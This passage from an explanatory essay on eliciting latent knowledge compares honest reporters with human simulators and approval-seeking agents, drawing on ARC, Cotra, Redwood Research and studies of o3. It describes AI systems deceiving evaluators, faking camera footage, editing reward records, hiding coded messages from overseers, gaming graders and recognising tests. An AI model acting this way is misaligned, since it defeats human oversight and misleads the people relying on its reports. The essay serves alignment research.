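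Alex's evaluators will sometimes be wrong. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward for hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun than for announcing it. Alex might also be rewarded for making a supply chain more efficient from day to day but more exposed to rare shortages, because evaluators notice the efficiency and underrate the risk. In each case, an agent that wants the intended result receives less reward than one that does whatever the evaluators will like, a strategy Cotra calls "playing the training game". An honest and obedient agent can at best receive the same reward, and only if training never gives Alex an opportunity to gain more by deception.

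The vault example gives the same count as the reporters. Suppose that in 10 of the guard's 1,000 simulated burglaries, the guard can't stop the thief but has time to tape a photograph of the diamond over the camera. The outcome-seeking guard loses the diamond and the human punishes it all 10 times. The approval-seeking guard tapes up the photograph and gets full reward.

However, the mistakes reach the two systems differently. The 10 glare labels are in the reporter's training data whatever the reporter answers. The human gives the guard a mistaken reward only if the guard tries the photograph, and a guard that wants the diamond to be safe has no reason to try it. Training can't reinforce an action the guard never takes. The guard could still try the photograph by accident, since agents in training often try actions more or less at random, and in the essay's *Appendices* on Cold Takes, Cotra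 argues that even one exploratory attempt to grab reward would be self-reinforcing. Errors in reward therefore favour the wrong goal less automatically than errors in labels favour the wrong reporter, at least when the agent has to discover the reward errors.

Mistaken rewards also don't determine which wrong goal the agent acquires. Cotra considers whether Alex might use security holes to edit the record of its actions, or to change the scoring software so that a "thumbs down" registers as a "thumbs up". An agent that cares about the stored number would use such a hole, but one that wants sincere approval would not. Cotra thinks these exploits are more speculative than flattery, and she isn't sure how often Alex would attempt them. An agent with a different long-term goal might also play the training game, because a high score makes later models more likely to resemble it. Mistaken rewards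 therefore provide evidence against the outcome goal, but not for the approval-seeking goal in particular.

### Could honesty win anyway?

One of several objections to the view that such errors matter much is that different evaluators' errors might cancel out. If Alex learned from people with many different values and misconceptions, their scores might have only the truth in common. Cotra agrees that this could make Alex less manipulative when it can't tell who is scoring it. But she expects Alex to pick up clues about the evaluator's knowledge and politics, and she thinks some weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery, are nearly universal. In the terms used by Friedl and colleagues, mixing evaluators turns learnable mistakes into noisy ones, but clues about the evaluator make them learnable again.

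Others have suggested to Cotra that telling the truth is simpler than keeping up a lie, or that Alex would learn to dislike deception while it was still bad at it and keep that aversion later. She replies that people also find lying difficult but do it when the stakes are high enough, as undercover agents do. An early aversion would also have to survive a long period in which deception was rewarded. She adds that a model with so much prior knowledge of machine learning might aim at reward almost from the start, so it shouldn't be thought of as an impressionable child.

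Some researchers also point out that gradient descent has repeatedly generalised better than theory predicted. Cotra replies that "better" has meant producing models that score highly. That record doesn't address her worry that a model could score highly without doing what the developers want.

Cotra concedes that if a policy of always being honest earned almost as much reward as playing the training game, its greater simplicity could possibly lead training to favor it, though she calls this "far from certain". This is close to ARC's margin of error, applied to an agent. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often evaluators are predictably wrong, and by how much. Cotra expects them to have large blind spots, so that honesty would lose significant reward. Her argument is much weaker if mistakes occur in 1% of cases, as in the vault, than if they occur in 20%.

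Her argument is conceptual. She wrote that experiments on 2022 models would hardly change her mind, because those models lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game. Simpler experiments can still test whether a capable model copies the errors of whoever labels its data, which is part of her argument.

### Students that outperform their teachers

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran such an experiment, with a weak model in place of the fallible human. They trained a small language model on a task and had it label examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels alone and checked whether it outperformed the weak model. They measured success by how much of the performance gap between the two models this training recovered. If the weak model got 60% of answers right and the strong model was capable of 90%, a score of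 75% after fine-tuning would mean that the strong model had recovered half the gap.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts how a GPT-4-level model was trained only to fit the labels of a GPT-2-level model. It did more than imitate those labels, and recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two models. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

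This result is compatible with Theorem 5.1 because the student isn't robustly capable in the theorem's sense. A student that corrects its teacher's mistakes disagrees with the teacher's labels, so it does worse on the training objective than a perfect imitator would. The experiment shows that real training can stop short of the optimum, and that this can be helpful.

One line of theory makes the connection between disagreement and improvement exact. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a bound that goes back to work by Charikar and colleagues in 2024:

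student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − *ε*).

The misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and *ε* is a residual term. Using error rates in place of the theorem's losses shows roughly how it works. The owner mislabelled 1% of situations because of the glare. A perfect human simulator has a misfit of zero, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement on the owner. The direct translator's misfit is 1%, which leaves an error of at most *ε*. The student improves only to the extent that it disagrees with its labels, and it has to disagree where they are wrong.

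The bound doesn't explain why a student would contradict the mistaken labels rather than the correct ones. Analyses of this type often assume that the student can represent the truth, and they typically ignore how training makes the student depend on the teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory in which the student improves because it can't fit the teacher's mistakes, but notes that such abstract frameworks typically don't guarantee the same result from practical training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* lists other explanations: the student may have more capacity than the teacher, its training may penalise complicated solutions more heavily, or training may end before the student has fully absorbed the errors. The paper then examines the role of the number of teacher-labelled examples in a simple linear model without any of these advantages. In a second version with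 a larger student, both that number and the student's size matter.

Some of these explanations are less reassuring than the original result. If a student avoids its teacher's errors only because training ended early, developers who train for longer could lose the benefit. Cotra warned in 2022 against betting that deep learning will be strong enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to exploit available reward.

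Which mistakes a student copies may matter more than how many there are. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one. In a simplified mathematical setting, the paper shows that weighting several supervisors by their raw errors can be arbitrarily worse than weighting them by what the student will inherit. An owner who mislabels 50 situations at random could therefore be a better teacher than one who mislabels 10 because of glare. This is much the same as the distinction between noisy and learnable mistakes, but it comes from a different branch of the theory.

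Weak teachers can also hold a student back. In distillation, a student learns to match another model's outputs. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes direct distillation from weaker models as ineffective, because their outputs follow a different distribution from the student's. Direct distillation also ties the student to a less capable policy and damages general abilities that the student already has. The paper instead isolates the difference between a stronger and a weaker model and applies it to the student's base model, so the student learns from the direction of improvement rather than by imitating a weak model. The vault's owner could use a method like this only if some pair of models already differed in how truthfully they reported tampering.

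For the owner, the most important difference is that GPT-2 makes the mistakes in these experiments, whereas the owner makes them in the vault. A large language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including human errors, but learning the quirks of one small network would have helped it much less in training. Christiano and colleagues likewise expect a capable predictor to contain a good model of human behaviour, which a reporter could reuse. Human mistakes may therefore be easier to learn than a weak model's, so a student that stopped making GPT-2's errors might still reproduce the owner's.

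## Which would training favour if the labels were perfect?

If the owner labels every training situation correctly, the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator depends on the biases of the training method. Developers can add a bias of their own, called a regulariser, which penalises some property of the model besides wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues would have training minimise

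total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The two reporters have the same loss on the answers, so the one with the smaller penalty has the smaller total, however small λ is. The developers therefore need a penalty that is always smaller for the translator. The theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved doesn't rule this out, because training with such a penalty is no longer indifferent between reporters that behave alike.

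ARC looked for a suitable penalty through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that strategy would produce the simulator. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely, so a penalty that fails in the game may still help in practice. ARC expected a practical attempt at ELK to use many of the ideas that failed.

### Why a larger predictor favours the simulator

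A penalty on complexity might make training favour the translator. The human simulator needs a model of how the owner thinks, including how the owner draws conclusions from footage. The translator only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, which looks simpler. Developers already have ways to push networks towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay, which keeps the numbers in the network small. They could also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator would then need very few definitions, while the simulator would still need most of its model of the owner.

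The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The owner's way of thinking doesn't change, so the simulator is no more complex than before. The translator has to connect the predictor's variables to the owner's concepts, and that connection can become longer. ARC's example is a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the translator needs a fairly short definition of a person. The definition gets progressively longer if the predictor works with molecules, atoms or fields. *ELK Proposal*, which describes a design that makes a predictor do part of its thinking in human terms, briefly makes the same argument that translation probably becomes more complex as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while the complexity of simulating a human is fixed.

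Let *h* be the complexity of the simulator and *t(n)* the complexity of the translator for a predictor of size *n*. If *t(n)* grows without limit, it exceeds *h* at some size, and beyond that size a complexity penalty selects the simulator.

ARC worked through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only counts of live cells and explain them with objects, such as one they call "D" that moves diagonally. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while the simulator must store how each object behaves. The pattern is short for a five-cell object but would be 10,000 times as long for an object of 50,000 cells, whereas "moves diagonally at speed 1" would take no more space. ARC estimates that the translator's complexity grows in proportion to the number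 of cells and that the simulator's grows more slowly.

The argument works only if predictors become stranger as they grow, so that human concepts correspond to ever more complicated combinations of their variables. Otherwise, even an enormous predictor might have a single variable that tracks the diamond, and the translator could stay short. Christiano and colleagues admit that their physics example isn't particularly realistic, and that it couldn't continue indefinitely because the physical world has finite complexity. The translator's complexity might therefore level off below the simulator's, since a model of everything a person knows about diamonds, cameras and thieves is also large. They reply that other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect, and that translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

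### Charging for time

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed the diamond's location, so the translator can look it up. The simulator has to run inference in the owner's model of the world before it can answer even a simple question.

The breaker can enlarge the predictor again. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, the translator may have to inspect a great many of them. But this time the translator's advantage could also grow, because it reuses the predictor's work while the simulator starts its inference from scratch, and some inference problems are extremely hard.

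Whether this advantage matters depends on the training questions. If the owner can answer them by fairly simple reasoning, the simulator's running time is fixed, so the translator is slower once the predictor is large enough. If a question requires breaking a strong code, the predictor probably can't answer it either, so the translator gains nothing. Developers would need correctly labelled questions that are hard to answer by human reasoning but that the predictor has already solved. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out such a dataset, and said this counterexample left "much more hope" than the earlier ones.

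*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising the reporter for the predictor's computation time. The predictor computes the forecast video last, "downstream" of everything else. A reporter that relies on the video has to wait for it, while the translator can stop once the variables describing what happened to the diamond are available. The penalty counts both the computation needed to produce the variables the reporter reads and the reporter's own computation. If it left out the reporter's own computation, a reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the raw inputs and repeating the predictor's work itself.

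Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips after he leaves. The translator can answer "No" once the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen rips, because the owner's conclusion depends on it.

This penalty fails if the thief is more careful. Suppose he tampers with the camera first, and takes the diamond only if nobody will ever be able to tell. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it has enough information to infer that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "Yes" whenever it can show that *either* the diamond will stay *or* the owner will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours it. The resulting reporter mixes translator and simulator, and it wrongly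 answers "Yes" when the diamond is stolen without a trace, which is the case the owner most needs to know about.

### Looking for signs of a simulator

ARC's remaining penalties depend on features that might distinguish a simulator from a translator. A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might find the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, but the same check would produce gibberish with a different predictor. A simulator needs only the videos and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors.

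To avoid this penalty, a simulator can store a description of the predictor it expects and give nonsensical answers if it finds any other, so that it works with only one predictor. Storing the description adds some complexity, but even a huge predictor can have a short description. For example, a simulation of physics may contain a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. In ARC's example, a thief tries to take the diamond, and the vault stops him 1% of the time. In another 1% of cases, the vault tampers with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some plans include an innocent-looking step, such as reading one memory location over and over, that raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor accounts for this, but the owner, who notices the step, still puts the chance at 1%.

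When a plan includes the step, about half the videos show a safe diamond. A human simulator explains those videos as the owner would, and the owner considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely. Across all plans with the step, the simulator therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defence about 25% of the time, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, it would report both about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a defence in 1%, with no such pattern. Each of the simulator's answers looks reasonable to the owner, but the correlation between them is suspicious.

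A bad reporter could start with the simulator's answers, search for correlations that the owner would find suspicious, and adjust the answers to remove them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the extra work this takes depends mostly on the owner's model and checks. If so, cheating would again take less work than translating once the predictor is complicated enough. They call this argument "very far from watertight".

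At first they thought the hard part was finding any loss function that favoured the translator. By the end they thought several of their penalties could handle the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

### What the prize contest added

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new approaches. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal could win if it handled the counterexamples ARC had already listed, even if ARC then found a new one.

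Several entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more with what is really happening, but a simulator can earn that reward by randomising. Suppose two futures have identical footage but a thief takes the diamond in only one of them. The translator's answers differ between the two and an ordinary simulator's don't, so rewarding variation might seem to favour the translator. But a simulator can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds that the owner would consider possible after seeing the footage, then describe that world. Its answers also differ between the two futures, but the differences don't depend on whether the diamond was taken.

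To rule out random answers, developers could reward a reporter when a second AI finds its answers useful, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter could then pass coded information to the second AI through its choice of words. Developers could fix the wording and require the answers to be consistent with each other. But the footage would still leave many facts open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and the reporter could encode information in its answers about them. Where tampering is plausible, whether it occurred is one of these open facts. ARC considered this assumption more pessimistic than its earlier ones, so it gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

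Other entrants tried to detect the simulator's model of the owner directly. If another AI can easily use the reporter's internal workings to predict human behaviour, the reporter probably contains such a model. The counterexample is a disguised simulator, whose workings are so scrambled that nobody can reuse them for anything else. Scrambling makes the simulator more complicated, but if simulation is much simpler than translation, the scrambled version can still be simpler.

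One proposal was to penalise sudden changes in an answer when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief raises a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The translator treats the ninth and tenth attempts almost identically, while the simulator suddenly changes its answer. To apply the penalty, developers would first have to define a small change in the world. They could define it as a small change in the predictor's internal state, but the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change with a large effect on the meaning. The translator, rather than the simulator, would then change its answer suddenly.

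A more direct response to the scaling argument is to train a series of reporters alongside increasingly powerful predictors. The first predictor is simple, so translating it should incur only a small penalty. After that, the penalty applies only to the change from one reporter to the next. The translator incurs a small penalty for each update, whereas switching to simulation incurs the whole of *h* at once. ARC points out that this resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that systems which start out honest will stay honest.

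The proposal may run into difficulty if a predictor acquires a completely new way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, it might begin to track moving objects as well as cells, and at first give this method very little weight in its predictions. The translator would immediately need a new dictionary for it. If that dictionary required more than *h*, it would take less to keep translating the old representation and simulate the owner for the new one. The proposal therefore depends on predictors changing gradually, and whether they do is partly an empirical question.

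*ELK Proposal* tries to make translation useful for prediction. At a random moment, the predictor must pass its work to a simulated human, who continues the thinking and passes it back. The human's thinking should help if the predictor has told them what is going on. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a counterexample in which the predictor could instead show the simulated human what several imaginary extra cameras would record. That would help just as much in training, but some tampering would fool the imaginary cameras too. *ELK Proposal* ends by estimating a 90% chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

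ARC also considered training on a sequence of increasingly careful human judges and hoping the model would extrapolate to the truth. It worried that the model would instead learn to simulate a judge somewhat better than any in training, who would still miss some tampering. Developers could label each answer with the quality of the judge who gave it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* does something close to this. But no training example shows what the label for a perfect judge should mean, and ARC expected that a model of how the labels arose might behave badly when given a label that no real judge could have received.

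### Could a few hard answers single out the truth?

Nearly all of these counterexamples depend on translation being demanding. Collin Burns, who led OpenAI's experiment with weak teachers, has argued that in one sense it may not be. A list could contain questions that no human can answer but a superhuman model could, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true. It could also contain the correct answers, which exist even though nobody knows them. A reporter that gets them all right can't just be repeating what people believe, so the list helps to specify the translator. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 answers would be enough to pick one reporter out of about a million.

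This argument concerns Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. A short program could search through the candidates for a reporter that gives the listed answers. That reporter might still be a huge and slow network, and the penalties on size and running time would apply to the network. The program is also short only if there are few candidates, because it must list enough answers to single one out. There are about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible reporters a million bits long, so singling one out could require about a million answers.

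Burns expects few serious candidates, because representing what is true and what a person would say is much more useful to a model than representing many other versions of the truth. Even if there were 500 candidates, nine well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify the right one. But this assumes that the predictor already contains something close to a variable for "this sentence is true", which would leave the reporter little to translate, and in ARC's worst case the predictor has no such variable.

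The choice of training questions matters too. A reporter could answer honestly about mathematics and still simulate the owner when asked about the diamond. To rule out such a reporter, the training set would need to include true answers about tampering that no human can detect.

The same method could also specify the simulator briefly, with a short list of answers that people would give, including a few mistakes. The argument is a reason to doubt that the translator's shortest description must grow with the predictor, but it doesn't show that this description is shorter than the simulator's.

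### Is the diamond a simpler goal than approval?

ARC's penalties apply to a reporter with its own parameters and running time. An agent trained as a single network may have no separate part that contains its goal, so developers might not be able to penalise the goal in the same way. But if training generally favours simple solutions, it should do so in agents too.

Suppose the vault's guard has a model of the world that uses human concepts, as a system trained on human writing might. The model includes both the diamond and the owner's opinions. To want the diamond to be safe, the guard needs to pick out the diamond. To want the owner to *think* it is safe, the guard also needs to pick out the owner and the owner's beliefs about the diamond, so the intended goal looks simpler for this one task.

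Suppose that the guard's model consists of atoms. The diamond becomes harder to pick out, but so does the owner's belief, which is a complicated pattern in the atoms of a brain. The scaling argument therefore doesn't fully apply here. A human simulator doesn't have to translate the predictor's model, because it takes the video from the predictor and applies its own model of a person, but an agent that cares about what the real owner believes has to find that belief in its model of the world.

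Two other goals would avoid most of this added complexity. The agent could aim for footage that its built-in model of a person would approve of, the closest match to the simulator, or it could aim directly at the camera image or the recorded reward. Christiano and colleagues give observations as an example of something simple in an agent's own model. If an agent thinks in very strange terms, simplicity may therefore favour a signal goal, but not necessarily the approval-seeking one.

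The comparison changes again when an agent learns many tasks. If the guard also writes software, bakes cakes and answers letters, "keep the diamond safe" covers only a small part of its work, while "do whatever scores well" covers all of it. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context, because it gets reinforced in more circumstances. The essay also compares reward-seekers with schemers, which seek reward only as a means to some long-term goal. A schemer needs extra reasoning about when to stop cooperating, and it may gradually lose that reasoning if it never uses it during training.

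This is a better argument against schemers than against the intended goal. "Do what the developers want" is also a single goal that covers every task, and with perfect rewards it earns exactly as much reward. An agent might find the scoring rule easier to work out than the developers' wishes, especially if it can see the tests its code has to pass. In other tasks, the user states plainly what they want, and the agent has to guess how somebody will score the result.

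Redwood Research adds that training need not favour reward over other simple goals. An agent could care about the reward that follows a single action, or about being the version that the developers deploy. A collection of narrower motives could also produce the same behaviour. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which considers what goals an imagined system called Agent-3 might develop, lists high scores alongside goals that were correlated with reward in training, such as knowledge or power. It also raises the possibility that Agent-3's final goals depend on which goals its initial training on internet text made more likely.

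There is now some evidence about what real training favours. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

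| Saved version | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Sensitivity to the grader also tended to rise during training across 14 coding tests, which used harmless preferences such as single or double quotation marks. When the researchers set other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, against each other, sensitivity to them changed comparatively little.

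Højmark and colleagues think that training favours attention to the grader because it is a general strategy that works in many environments. Their results fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because any mistaken rewards in training would have pushed the model in the same direction. The experiment also used an automated grader, so it is better evidence about signal goals in general than about a desire for human approval.

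### Does a reward-seeker have to think harder?

A speed penalty counts against the human simulator because it has to work out the owner's conclusion for every question. An agent that wants approval might seem to have the same problem, because it would have to predict what the owner will think before each action. An agent that wants the diamond to be safe could guard it without making that prediction.

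But an agent can save the results of its reasoning. A guard that makes 1,000 decisions in a night can work out once that stopping thieves earns approval, then guard the diamond out of habit, provided it notices when something unusual makes the question worth reopening. Redwood Research argues that agents that seek the reward following each action can store most of their reasoning in this way. It considers such agents somewhat less plausible when each action is a single token, a fragment of text about the size of a word, because that leaves little computation for each action.

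The human simulator can take shortcuts too. In easy training situations, a reporter could check whether the footage shows a diamond and nothing obviously wrong, without simulating most of the owner's reasoning. It would then be less strictly a simulator, but it would still miss the photograph over the lens.

Storing the reasoning also makes it harder to say what the agent wants. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. A guard that acts entirely from habit doesn't meet that definition, even if the habit began as a way to earn reward. It would also have no reason to tape up a photograph when the opportunity came. The dangerous agent has to keep checking for such opportunities, so it can't avoid all the extra reasoning, though it may need only a quick check on most occasions.

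In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Some of those actions may have come from habits that required no new reasoning about the grader. The models may also have reasoned about the grader without writing it down, in which case the figures don't show whether they saved any computation.

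### Carrying over the other penalties

The penalty on downstream variables has a fairly natural counterpart for goals. The owner's judgement is downstream of the diamond's safety, so an agent that wants approval has to forecast further ahead than one that cares about the diamond. The case of the careful thief also undermines this argument. Once an approval-seeking guard has taped a photograph over the lens, it can be confident of approval and stop forecasting, while a guard with the outcome goal has to keep track of the diamond all night.

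Penalising agents that work with many models of the world would be harder. In principle, developers could replace the guard's model with another and see whether its goal still made sense. A goal that refers to a particular set of internal variables for the diamond would probably fail this test, while a goal about the recorded reward might pass. But the test requires the agent's goal and its model of the world to be separate parts, which they may not be in an agent trained as one network. An agent could also memorise the model it expected, as the bad reporter does.

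Consistency checks carry over best. Developers could stage the same burglary with the camera on and off, and see whether the guard tries less hard when nobody will know the result. The experiment on o3 is a check of this kind, except that it changes what the model believes about the grader and keeps the task the same.

It also runs into the same counterexample, since an agent can try to look consistent. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models recognised such a choice as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that. The transcripts are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. To make such recognition less likely, the researchers put the claims about the grader in the training documents instead of the prompt.

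## Does a human simulator try to win approval?

A human simulator and an approval-seeking agent both need to predict how the owner will judge the footage from the vault. The simulator uses that prediction to answer a question, while the agent can also use it to choose what the owner will see.

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 new situations contain tampering that no human could detect. The simulator is wrong in those 50, or 5%, and right in the rest. Its answers don't cause any of the tampering. If the thieves were less skilled and tampered undetectably in only 1% of situations, the simulator would be wrong in only 1%.

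Suppose an approval-seeking agent runs the vault and has two options each night. If it guards the diamond, the diamond has a 0.90 probability of looking safe to the owner in the morning, because a thief occasionally gets through. If it fakes the camera image, the probability is 0.99. The agent therefore fakes the image every night. Over 1,000 nights it can expect 990 favourable judgements instead of 900, and the footage is false on all 1,000. An agent with the outcome goal guards the diamond every night, because a fake image doesn't stop a thief.

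To put this in symbols, let *J* be the owner's judgement, *o* what the system observes and *a* an action. The simulator outputs the most probable value of *J* given *o*. The agent picks the action *a* that gives the highest value of

P(*J* = "safe" | *o*, the agent does *a*).

Both calculations can use the same model of the owner, but in the agent's case the judgement depends on something that the system controls.

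The agent and the simulator also respond differently to better security. If extra cameras cut the success rate of faking from 0.99 to 0.91, the agent would still fake the image every night, but at 0.89 it would stop altogether. The simulator's error rate instead falls gradually as undetectable tampering becomes rarer. A real trained agent would probably be less consistent, since its choices are often partly random, but further training would keep pushing it towards the option that earns more approval.

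*MONA* (2025) describes a small simulated world, Camera Dropbox, that offers a similar choice. On a grid, usually four cells by four, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends as soon as a camera detects a box going into the hole, so an agent that leaves the camera alone gets only one box in. The agent can instead block the camera with a box and then push every box into the hole. With two boxes, this earns 2 points minus at most 0.50, because an episode lasts no more than 50 steps, so blocking the camera earns more whenever there is time to finish. The designers wanted only one box in the hole. In their own scoring, which the agent doesn't see, the second box cancels out the first.

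Camera Dropbox differs slightly from the vault because the boxes really do go into the hole. The agent disables the device that would have stopped it, but doesn't fake a result. The example still shows why the ability to act matters, since a model that could only predict what the camera would record might understand the game just as well but couldn't block the camera.

### How a planner makes the simulator dangerous

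A human simulator can do much more harm when another process uses its answers to choose actions. In ARC's design, a search procedure uses them to pick the vault's plans. Christiano and colleagues warn that if training produces the human simulator, they are "back to incentivizing the SmartVault to tamper with sensors" whenever tampering would fool the human.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 possible plans fakes the image undetectably. An owner who picked a plan at random would almost never get one of these, but a planner that examines 10,000 plans will find about ten. If the simulator gives each fake a 99% chance of keeping the diamond safe, and gives the best honest plan 90%, the planner will choose one of the fakes, even though the simulator is wrong about only 0.1% of all plans. A direct translator would give the fakes low scores, so the planner would choose the best way of guarding the diamond.

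A planner would also exploit other bad reporters, such as the one that answers "Yes" whenever it can show that either the diamond will stay or the owner will think so. Thieves careful enough to fool this reporter may be rare, but Christiano and colleagues add in a footnote that the vault's own actions could do the tampering, for instance because no other actions would get a "Yes" from the reporter. The planner can arrive at such actions just by searching for plans that score well, without any desire for approval.

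Even together, the planner and the simulator are not quite an approval-seeking agent. The planner scores forecast videos with its existing model of human judgement. According to Christiano and colleagues, this is what Tom Everitt and others call current-RF (reward function) optimization. An agent that does this scores future outcomes with its present reward function, so it gains nothing by planning to replace that function. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter present this as a way to avoid tampering with the reward function.

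In the vault example, drugging the owner into approving of everything would not raise a plan's score, because the score comes from a model of the sober owner. Putting a photograph over the camera lens would still raise it, because the model takes the video as input. An agent that wants the real owner's approval could benefit from either trick.

| | Gains from a photograph over the lens | Gains from changing the owner's standards |
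|---|---|---|
| **Human simulator alone** | No | No |
| **Planner that relies on the simulator** | Yes | No |
| **Approval-seeking agent** | Yes | Yes |

### Is the problem a goal or a structure?

There is a good argument that describing the human simulator as a reporter that wants to look good misses the point of ELK. Suppose we train a system without a predictor, directly on questions that people can answer, and every label is correct. The system might learn to work out the answer, or it might learn to work out what a person would say. The second approach adds a step without making the answers more accurate, so the first seems at least as likely. If we then ask a question that is too hard for any human, the system will probably fail whichever approach it learned, even if it wants to be honest, because nothing in its training taught it to answer questions that hard.

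A predictor can get around this limit because it learns from camera footage, which doesn't depend on what people can label. But reasoning from the video, much as the owner does, may be easier for the reporter than translating a large and strange predictor. On this view, the simulator fails because it works out its own answers instead of reading them from the predictor. Other possible reporters also do this, and some reason in ways no human would. Developers who want to solve ELK should therefore aim for a reporter with the right structure, and whether it also has the right objective is a separate problem.

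ARC's definition mostly supports this. The simulator is a procedure for filling in the human's Bayes net from a video and a list of actions, and it contains no variable for a rating. Christiano and colleagues also list the incentives of powerful optimisers among the topics that ELK work sets aside. Christiano started from the more alarming possibility that training would produce a system that competently chooses actions for their consequences. The problem of translating between two models of the world emerged from that. The report's language isn't entirely consistent, though. Elsewhere it calls the simulator a "myopic" way of "playing the training game", meaning that it gives the most convincing answer it can to each question without considering the others.

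The structural argument doesn't fit every simulator. A good predictor needs a model of human behaviour, so it may have a variable for what the owner will believe. A reporter that read this variable would be looking up its answer in the predictor, as the direct translator does, but it would still answer "Yes" when a photograph covered the lens because it would be reading the wrong variable. Christiano and colleagues think it is almost inevitable that the reporter will share the predictor's model of people if the two train together. They concentrate on reporters that model people independently because they expect that problem to be harder. A method that stopped a reporter from using the predictor's model of people might not stop it from building its own.

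The argument also makes little distinction between reasoning like the owner and predicting the owner. The two would differ if the owner's sister, who has a second camera, took over the labelling. A reporter that reasons like the owner would answer as before, while one that predicts whoever is labelling would change its answers once it learned about the sister and her camera. The predicting reporter also fits the labels better if they contain mistakes that depend on who made them, so the structural argument is strongest when the labels are perfect. It shows that a reporter can repeat what the owner would believe without having any goal, but not that a trained reporter will have none.

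### Three reporters that tell people what they want to hear

Suppose a thief has taped a photograph over the lens and left with the diamond. This time the owner also has a note from a guard, who visited the vault and found the pedestal empty. Three reporters that might all seem to be "telling humans what they want to hear" would respond differently:

- **The human simulator** says what a person would believe from the video and the actions alone. It answers "Yes".
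- **The rating predictor** says what the owner will mark as correct. It knows about the note and expects the owner to trust the guard, so it answers "No".
- **The persuader** looks for an answer that will change the owner's mind. It answers "Yes, the guard went to the wrong room".

The rating predictor gives the true answer here, so predicting a rating can be better than predicting an unaided belief, depending on what the rater knows. The rating predictor is the evaluation simulator for an owner who has the guard's note. The persuader is more like the agent that fakes the image. If the owner would accept a plain "No" with probability 0.7 and the story about the wrong room with probability 0.8, the persuader tells the story.

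The persuader can score higher than the rating predictor only if the owner reads the answer before reaching a verdict. Suppose instead that the owner first seals a written verdict in an envelope, then gives the reporter a point if its answer matches. The answer can't change the verdict, so the persuader can do no better than predict it. If the owner reads the answer first, the highest-rated answer may well be the persuasive one. In that case, a reporter that is good enough at finding highly rated answers will behave like the persuader.

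### What "unmediated" rules out

The sealed envelope is an example of what Friedl and colleagues call an unmediated decision task. In their diagrams, the descendants of a decision *D* are the variables that it affects, directly or through other variables. The ancestors of the utility *U* are the variables that affect the score. A task is unmediated if

descendants of *D* ∩ ancestors of *U* = ∅.

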